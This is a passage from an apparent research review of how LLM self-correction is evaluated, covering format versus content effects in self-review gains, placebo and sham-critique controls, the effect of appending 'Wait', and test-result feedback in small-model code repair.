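| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
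| Qwen3.5-2B, ARC-Challenge | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the model didn't change a single readable answer. Its whole gain came from questions where the program found no answer in the first response. The 2-billion-parameter model's result on MMLU is even more misleading, because its accuracy rose by 8 points while its readable answers got worse. Across the 12 cells in which at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effect was larger than the content effect by a median of 5.5 points.

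The exception is TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, where the 4-billion-parameter model changed about 11% of its readable answers and gained 3 points. Chen, Qu and Wang treat this as a small but real benefit of a second look.

#### Two versions of the prompts

An earlier version of the study had prompts with a placeholder for the answer, which the models sometimes copied instead of filling in. The review request also led to long responses that hit the length limit. Reviewing seemed to lower the 2-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 5.3 points with those prompts and raise it by 8.0 with the corrected ones, so a researcher could have reported either harm or benefit depending on the prompts.

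Chen, Qu and Wang attribute nearly all of such swings to format, which holds for this example but not for every cell. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest model's content part went from +4.4 to −4.7 points between the two versions, while its format part moved by only 4.4. The program that extracted answer letters under the old prompts sometimes picked up a stray letter from the reasoning, which may explain this case. But the 2-billion-parameter model's content part also moved on GSM8K, which has no answer letters, from −9.0 to about −2.4.

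#### Forcing a readable answer

When the first answer is unreadable and the second is right, the model may still have changed its answer as well as its format. To test this, Chen, Qu and Wang kept the text of both responses and added a short phrase asking for the final answer. They then restricted what the model could write next to an option letter or, on GSM8K, the characters of a number, so every answer was readable. If the original gain came only from format, the total change should shrink to the content part.

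It mostly did. On MMLU, the 9-billion-parameter model's gain fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points, which closes 67% of the gap between the original gain and the content part of less than one point. The median closure was 71%, but the paper is inconsistent about which cells this covers. The abstract gives it for all 14 cells tested and the main text for eight, but only six meet the stated requirement that at least 8% of first answers be unreadable. Those six do have a median of 71%, and they range from 55% to 85%.

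Gains of about 5 points remained for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models on MMLU. Chen, Qu and Wang suggest that the content part may miss some real changes on questions with unreadable first answers, or that asking for a letter is itself a small new attempt. A review turn may also help by letting the model finish reasoning that was cut off at the length limit, which is more than a change of format but isn't error correction. Raising the length limit for the first answer would test this.

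In a related test, Chen, Qu and Wang skipped the review and continued the original response with "Therefore, my final answer is". On GSM8K with the old prompts, this phrase produced the right answer for 63.5% of the 4-billion-parameter model's unreadable responses, compared with 19% for the full two-round review. The phrase is close to a placebo because it prompts the model to answer but not to check its work. In two of the eight cells where the test was reliable, the review did clearly better than the phrase. The researchers repaired their answer-reading program partway through the test, and they call the result exploratory.

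#### Larger models

They then tried two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Reviewing raised accuracy by 8.0 to 27.5 points in all five cells, but the content part of the gain was exactly zero in each. In three cells, no readable answer changed between right and wrong. In the other two, a few did, but as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

The zeros show that a gain of 27.5 points can occur without any measured change of answer, but they are weak evidence of whether these models could correct their reasoning on hard problems. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, and four of the five cells break the study's own rule that this share must stay below 25%. The largest gain, for Hy3 on MMLU, comes from 153 questions, and the program could read both answers on only 51% of them. Those were probably the easier questions, where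 a model has little to correct, since a model that needs less working is less likely to reach the length limit.

The main study has weaknesses too. Chen, Qu and Wang disclose that they added the rule about unreadable answers after seeing early results and that they didn't register their plan publicly. The decomposition doesn't depend on either weakness, since it is only arithmetic, and any researcher who has saved the responses can repeat it.

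#### Format control and placebo control

Removing format effects can still leave a placebo effect in the content part, which shows that readable answers changed and whether they got better, but not why they changed. On TriviaQA, a request to repeat the answer might have produced the same 3-point gain. In five of the six cells with the smallest models, reviewing changed between 7% and 20% of readable answers and lowered accuracy. Random changes would also have lowered accuracy, so these results don't show that a review does more harm than any other second message.

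A placebo turn would also control for part of the format effect. It would give the 9-billion-parameter model a second chance to write a readable answer on MMLU, so much of the 13.8 points would probably appear under the placebo too. Any remaining difference could still include a format effect if the review led to longer responses. A careful study should therefore include a placebo turn and apply the split to both conditions.

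### Appending "Wait" to a wrong answer

Some results look much more like real correction. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the mistake was in the user's message. In the other, it was in the model's own unfinished response, and the model continued from there. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer to 65.2% of mathematics problems when the user had made the mistake, but to only 1.9% when the mistake appeared in its own response. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

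$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own response}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot was 97% for Llama-3.1-8B and averaged 64.5% across 14 models without built-in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut it by an average of 89.3%.

Tsui compared "Wait" with two other words. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of problems, all of which start with a mistake in the model's own response:

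| Word added after the mistake | Very easy questions | GSM8K problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Lucky guesses can't explain the GSM8K column, because a model is very unlikely to hit the right number by chance. The models could evidently solve most of these problems but didn't until something made them continue. Chance matters more for the very easy questions, because half of them ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model that chose the wrong number can correct its answer just by switching to the other.

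"But" and "However" are active controls, since both suggest that an objection will follow. The comparison included no neutral word, such as "So" or "Also", and no plain line break. A model that has just written "The answer is 3" will often end its response there. Any added word makes it continue, and continuing may be enough to get a fresh solution. The gap of more than 18 points between "Wait" and the other two words on GSM8K shows that the choice of word matters, but we don't know how much of the first 42 points a neutral word would have produced.

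The design also can't show how often adding "Wait" turns a right answer into a wrong one, because every response starts with a mistake. Anyone who wants to add "Wait" to all of a model's answers would need to test it on right answers too.

Tsui did include a proper placebo in another part of the study. Tsui compared the model's internal activations in the two conditions and found a direction that tracks whether a mistake belongs to the user or to the model. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B along that direction raised its accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. The placebo, a shift of the same size in a random direction, left accuracy at 1.9%, which rules out that any disturbance of the model would help. The random shift can't replace the missing neutral-word control for "Wait", though, because "Wait" barely moves the activations along the direction Tsui found and seems to work in some other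 way.

These results also mostly concern mistakes that the researcher inserted. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may lack the knowledge to fix most natural errors, and adding "Wait" can't supply it.

### Presenting a mistake under another chat role

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, used better controls for a similar question. They inserted a wrong intermediate result into a model's reasoning and kept the tasks where the model failed to correct it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In most conditions, they also repeated the wrong claim word for word somewhere else in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in a system message labelled as memory. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B on 30 arithmetic problems:

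| Where the wrong claim appears again | Responses that explicitly reject it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.7% |
| In the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| In a system message, inside a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| Inside a plain tag with no role | 40.0% |
| In a user's message | 43.3% |
| In a system message, inside a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

The nonsense tag, "xqzy", is the closest thing to a neutral token in any of these studies. It had the same role, position and surrounding wording as the "memory" tag, but the model rejected the claim 40 points less often with the nonsense tag. Repeating the claim in the model's own reasoning, which controls for the reminder itself, had little effect. Together, these controls make it very hard to argue that any extra text would have had the same effect as the "memory" tag.

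The placebo results also weaken part of the paper's explanation. Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that the failure to correct depends largely on the claim's chat role. But a system message with a nonsense tag did no better than a plain tag with no role. On this model, the word "memory" seems to matter more than the system role, as they acknowledge in an appendix. They tested the nonsense tag on only one model and one type of problem.

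Repeating the experiment showed how uncertain the small differences are. In a second run at temperature 0, the audit request alone scored 30.0%, up from 16.7% in the first run and the same as the nonsense tag's first-run score. The "memory" tag kept its large advantage, scoring 80.0% in the second run.

The main limitation is that the correction rate doesn't measure accuracy. A response counts as a correction only if it names the wrong claim and rejects it. Qwen2.5-72B reached the right final answer on 76.7% of the problems with the audit request alone, usually by solving them again without pointing out the mistake, and on 80.0% with the "memory" tag. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same tag raised explicit rejections from 0% to 86.7%, while right final answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. Chen, Su and colleagues therefore have good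 evidence that how a mistake is presented affects whether a model points it out, but no evidence that this leads to more right answers.

### Re-reading published gains

If a study reports repairs and damage separately, readers can at least compare them with what content-free changes would produce. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) trains a model to reason about audio recordings and to reconsider with phrases such as "Let me listen again". In 1,132 responses with such a phrase, the paper compares the final answer with the one the model seemed to favour just before the phrase. It found 99 repairs and 56 cases of damage, a net gain of 43 answers, or 3.8 percentage points.

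Before the phrase, 724 answers were right and 408 were wrong. The repair rate is therefore 24% and the damage rate 8%. If each question had four options, the content-free alternatives would look like this:

| | Repairs | Damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 99 | 56 | +43 |
| Random changes at the same damage rate | 11 | 56 | −45 |
| The same number of changes on near-ties | about 78 | about 78 | 0 |

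Neither alternative fits, and a split as uneven as 99 to 56 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the answers did improve. But the phrase may not have caused the improvement. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, inferred the earlier answer from unfinished reasoning, and an early guess will often be worse than a final answer whatever comes in between. The experiment lacks a control in which the model continues from the same point with a neutral phrase. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the 3.8 points came from reconsidering.

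*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) comes closer to the right design. It gave 11 models the same first answers to yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, then tested five wordings of the request to revise. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral wording least. Stronger pressure to switch answers increased damage to correct answers more than repairs of wrong ones. If we treat the neutral wording as a rough placebo, pressing the model to switch had a negative content effect. But the neutral wording still asked for a revision, so the study can't show how much accuracy the models would have lost by only repeating their answers.

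*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reduces the hint that the answer is wrong by telling the reviewing model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong. According to Chen, Qu and Wang, that study found benefits on some tasks with constraints that a model can check, but not on open reasoning. Even with this instruction, the model still gets extra text and another attempt, so these benefits can't be corrected for a placebo effect either.

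One well-known gain can no longer be tested against a placebo turn, because in September 2024 OpenAI retired the version of GPT-3.5 that showed it. The gain came from IoE, a method that prompts a model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise, then to choose between the two answers if they differ. Its inventors reported that GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.9% to 77.1% after the review and to 78.5% after the final choice. Chen, Qu and Wang ran the same prompts on two newer models, and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 81.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 89.5% to 88.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. They trace part of these losses to the required answer format, which marks the answer with the same symbols that Qwen models use for headings. The results make it doubtful that IoE works on other models, but they don't show that the original gain was false.

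## Whether the content of a critique matters

A model often gets feedback on its answer from a test program, a person or another model, unlike in intrinsic self-correction. Researchers often summarize the evidence as showing that external facts help while self-generated critique does not. Testing this claim requires separating the effect of the information in a critique from the effect of everything else that comes with it.

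### Four parts of a feedback message

Suppose a model gives 52 dollars as the price of a jacket after two discounts, when the right answer is 54. It then receives this critique: "You answered 52. That is wrong. The second discount applies to the reduced price." If its next answer is right, the sentence about the discount is only one possible cause.

| Part of the feedback | In the example | Comparison that isolates it |
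|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | The model solves the problem again | A fresh attempt at the original question, against the first answer |
| The old answer | "You answered 52" | The same message with and without the old answer |
| News that the answer was wrong | "That is wrong" | A new attempt with and without this notice |
| Specific information about the error | The sentence about the second discount | The real critique, against a sham critique of the same answer |

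A sham critique looks like feedback on an answer but contains no correct, specific information about it. A generic sham could replace the sentence about the discount with "Make sure that each step follows from the one before". This is still advice, so it may help a little. A mismatched sham uses a criticism from a different problem, such as "The train leaves an hour later than you assumed". It is as detailed as a real critique, but it may confuse the model. If the model does better with the real critique than with the mismatched sham, but no better than with the generic one, the mismatched sham probably hurt its performance.

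### Failed code, test results and generic bullets

İşcan's June 2026 study comes closest to separating all four parts. It used three code-writing models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and Python problems from two benchmarks. İşcan selected 290 problem-model pairs for which all eight earlier attempts had failed the public tests. Each condition gave the model four new attempts per pair. A pair counted as solved if at least one new program passed both the public tests and hidden tests that appeared in no prompt.

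The failure notice read "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution." The test facts listed up to six public tests that the program had failed, with the input and expected output of each. The generic bullets had the same layout and number of points but stated only general requirements for a program.

| Added to the problem | Units solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
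| Failure notice | 23 |
| Failed code and failure notice | 8 |
| Failed code, failure notice and generic bullets | 11 |
| Failed code, failure notice and test facts | 26 |
| Test facts only | 15 |

Fresh attempts without any feedback solved 26 units that eight earlier attempts had missed. Attempts given code and test facts also solved 26, so someone who had run only that condition would have credited the feedback with all of them.

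The model solved fewer units when shown its own failed program than when it started afresh. Fresh attempts solved 25 units that the failed-code condition missed, and missed 7 that it solved (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). Being told about the failure doesn't seem to be the reason, because adding that notice to fresh attempts lowered the total only from 26 to 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the failed code as well lowered it to 8. İşcan doesn't attribute this drop to the code itself, because including it also made the prompt nearly three times as long, and no condition added irrelevant code of the same length.

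Comparing test facts with generic bullets best isolates the effect of specific information, because both conditions showed the same failed program and notice, and the prompts had almost the same average length. 22 units were solved with the test facts but not the bullets, and 7 with the bullets but not the test facts, a net gain of 15 (p = 0.004). Adding the bullets to the failed code raised the number of solved units by only three, so text that merely looks like feedback explains little of the gain.

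However, test facts also specify what the function should return for particular inputs, which can clear up an ambiguous problem description. A useful extra control would list tests that the program had passed, since these also describe the task but don't reveal the error. The condition with only test facts is some evidence against clarification as the explanation. If extra examples were enough, that condition should have beaten fresh attempts, but it solved 11 fewer units.

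İşcan also ran the experiment on 60 other units, where the advantage of test facts over bullets reversed. One unit was solved only with the test facts, and three only with the bullets. Four units are too few to overturn a result based on 29. But İşcan had already used the 290 main units in an exploratory run, so these 60 were the experiment's only check on new units, and they don't support the main finding.

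### The tie with fresh attempts

The model solved 26 of 290 units when given failed code with test facts, and also 26 with fresh attempts, but this doesn't prove that the two methods work equally well. The 95% interval for the difference is −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, so either method could still be better by about half of the 9% solve rate. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 2,120 units by Singh's formula, because 40 of the 290 units were solved by only one of the two methods.

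The two methods had only six solved units in common. With success this rare, two batches of attempts will mostly solve different problems whatever the prompt contains. The results of fresh attempts with and without the short failure notice also differed on 33 units. The small overlap therefore doesn't show that feedback helps with problems that fresh attempts can't solve.

The equal totals may also hide opposite effects. On the 159 units where the failed program had passed no public tests, code with test facts solved eight fewer units than fresh attempts. On the 109 units where it had passed at least a third of the public tests, code with test facts solved ten more. İşcan noticed this difference only after seeing the data, and then ran new attempts on 69 units of the second type. In the new attempts, code with test facts solved six more units than fresh attempts (p = 0.07), but only one more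 than code with generic bullets.

The model therefore solved five more units with the generic bullets than with fresh attempts in this follow-up, after solving 15 fewer in the main experiment. One possible explanation is that keeping the earlier program in the prompt helps when it is nearly correct and hurts when it is far from correct, whatever comments come with it. The differences are small, though, and this follow-up wasn't part of the original plan. In another follow-up on the same 69 units, İşcan also showed the model what its program had returned on each test. With this richer feedback, the model also solved one more unit than with the corresponding placebo.

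### Learned error patterns against a placebo

*Form, Not Content?*, İşcan's July 2026 study, tested a program that learns which kinds of error matter and uses this to write repair prompts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had four attempts at each of 40 hard problems. It solved 10 with the learned error patterns and 12 with a placebo that kept the task and layout but removed the error facts. It solved 8 when the error facts came from a different problem, and 7 with a version of the program that had stopped learning.

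İşcan also tried training the model on the error information. After training on 1,964 examples that paired failed programs with their own errors, the model solved 8 problems, the same number as without training. After training on the same errors shuffled among the examples, it solved 10.

Error information may still be useful despite these results. In each prompt comparison, only six to eight of the 40 problems had different outcomes under the two prompts. With six, the exact test reaches p < 0.05 only if all six favour the same condition. İşcan designed the experiment to detect an advantage of five problems over the placebo, so it could easily have missed a real advantage of two or three.

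The totals also count only public tests, because İşcan reserved the hidden tests for a method that first beat its controls. In the June study, fresh attempts led code with test facts by 42 units to 35 on public tests, but both totals fell to 26 after the hidden tests. A two-problem lead on public tests could disappear or reverse in the same way.

The July result still counts against the simplest form of the claim about external facts. The error patterns came from running programs rather than from the model's opinion of its own work, yet they did no better than a placebo.

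Both studies may be weak evidence about larger models. A model can benefit from seeing a failed test only if it can work out why the program failed, which very small models may often be unable to do. A larger model may also be less likely to copy faults from the code it is shown, and İşcan accepts that the harm from failed code could shrink or vanish with size. Even among the small models tested, the share of the 40 problems solved under at least one of three sampling settings rose from 27.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 60% at 1.5 billion. The problems were also chosen because small models kept failing them, and a much larger model might solve many on its first attempt.

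### Exact feedback on larger models

In 2023, before these studies, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. They found that the content of the criticism barely mattered. If an outside checker decides when to stop, a model can eventually reach a correct colouring through repeated attempts, whatever feedback it receives between them. But GPT-4 was much weaker than current models.

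The best recent evidence on larger models comes from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules a program could check, such as using an exact number of words and keeping certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. For length, it gave the current word count, the target, and the number of words to add or delete. Each model could revise up to eight times.

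Averaged over three types of task, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so accurate external facts aren't enough if the model can't act on them. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B reached 56.0%, which shows that size isn't the only factor. Better first drafts don't explain such gaps either, because Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often in six comparisons where it and another small model revised the same drafts.

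In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues held a draft fixed, varied the target length, and changed the feedback to match. Some models apparently used the specific numbers in the feedback. Gemma 2 9B's typical edit came close to the requested change, whether it had to add or delete words. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from deleting 10 words to adding 20. A generic sham such as "the length is wrong" would not have included the number of words for Gemma to cut.

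The task also stated the target, so a model could have counted its own words. Because the main experiments had neither a sham report nor a baseline of fresh attempts, they can't show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 99.8% came from the exact reports, or how well it would have scored with a vague message or by trying again. İşcan's finding that feedback and fresh attempts performed equally well therefore remains untested on models this strong.

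### Whether the old answer gets in the way

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, contained an exact repeat of a draft the model had already submitted. The researchers took runs that had got stuck in this way and deleted every earlier draft and report, keeping only the current ones. This reduced the chance of an immediate repeat by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repeats more likely.

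A model's earlier replies can affect its final answer even when nobody criticises them. Li, Fu and colleagues (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) studied conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of a task bit by bit. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

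The average combines very different results across tasks. Scores rose by 0.22 when the model had to call software functions and fell by 0.13 when it had to write code. The fall seems to contradict İşcan's finding that old code does harm, but İşcan's programs had all failed, while the earlier replies in these conversations could contain sound partial work. The models were also far larger.

In one of two good controls, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply. On a subset of 264 conversations, this gave a gain of 0.068, almost exactly the same as the 0.069 from using the word once. A shorter history therefore doesn't explain the improvement, at least when length is counted in words.

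The other control reran conversations without editing them. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, neutral replies scored 0.36 higher than the unedited reruns. This difference is much larger than the overall effect, probably because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. All the runs used temperature 0, so an unedited rerun tends to reproduce the original failure, while any change to the text may lead the model to respond differently. A better control would make an irrelevant edit, such as adding a remark about the weather, and leave the earlier replies in place.

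### Self-written critiques and plain retries

Testing the second half of the claim, that self-generated critique doesn't help, requires a comparison with a retry that has no critique. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) included a retry-only condition and used questions with fixed answers. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) adapted the method to a more open task and reports that the gains from fuller reflection were less clear than in the earlier study.

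In one study, eight leading models from 2025 had to write new trick questions for a psychological test. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy an existing test item. Three models judged the questions. When a question failed, the model that wrote it explained the failure and wrote itself advice as keywords, an explanation or instructions. It then tried again with one of these, or with only a request to replace the failed question.

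The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, averaged over the four methods. It couldn't have fallen, because the models kept their valid questions and retried only the failures. Keywords and instructions were not significantly better than the plain retry. The explanation was, overall, but its advantage was not significant in six of the eight models when each was tested separately. This is weak evidence that the content of a self-written critique can help a little.

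Weatherhead and colleagues put more weight on the type of mistake. In 85% of cases where a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first, compared with 75% if the types of failure had been shuffled at random. They conclude that the gains come largely from having another chance rather than from real correction. The results on keywords and instructions support this, but the repeated failures are harder to interpret. A model that often copies existing questions will probably do so in two unrelated attempts, even without a critique. The original type of failure recurred in 89% of failed attempts with the plain retry and about 84% with the three critiques, so the critiques didn't make repetition more common.

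The judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, and a single judge's objection was enough to fail a question. Some second attempts may therefore have passed because of a marking error rather than an improvement.

### Explanations that make a judge more confident

Model judges can also respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 assess forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In one experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the data and statistics behind the forecast, and 39.2% when they also saw a fluent explanation.

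The results don't rule out a useful effect. The 95% interval for the odds of a correct judgment corresponds to an accuracy of about 25% to 51% with the explanation. The explanations also only restated in words the numbers that the judges already had, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a judge receives new facts.

Lukassen and colleagues report that, in the placebo experiment, explanations made the judges more confident, and that the presence of text, rather than its content, produced the increase. In another task, explanations appeared to make the judges worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data. Anyone testing critiques should therefore measure whether the revised answers are right, since a sham critique might also make a model judge more confident.

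### Source and accuracy

External facts and self-generated critiques differ in content as well as source. A failed test result in İşcan's experiment was accurate and specific and included the expected output, whereas a model's account of its own mistake may be vague or false. If the test result helps more, that may be because it is accurate, and the same sentence might have worked just as well if the model had written it.

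To separate the effect of a statement's correctness from the effect of its label, a researcher could present a correct statement about an error either as a test report or as the model's own critique, and do the same with a false statement. None of these studies did so. Chen, Su and colleagues came close: they presented the same wrong claim under different labels and found that the labels had no significant effect on final accuracy.

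Whether external facts help also depends on what else the user can do. In İşcan's main experiment, they helped a great deal if the failed code had to stay in the prompt, but apparently not at all if the user could start afresh. Earlier findings are also mixed. İşcan cites a 2024 study by Olausson and colleagues in which feedback from human experts improved code repair for the same number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues cite *Feedback Friction* (2025), which found that models could persist with wrong answers even when the critic had access to the right one.

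A more defensible claim is that accurate, specific facts can help a model revise an answer it has been shown, if it can use them. The best direct evidence is the net gain of 15 units over generic bullets. That gain came from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and did not recur in the small second sample. Most styles of self-written critique did about as well as a plain retry, which does not rule out a modest benefit.
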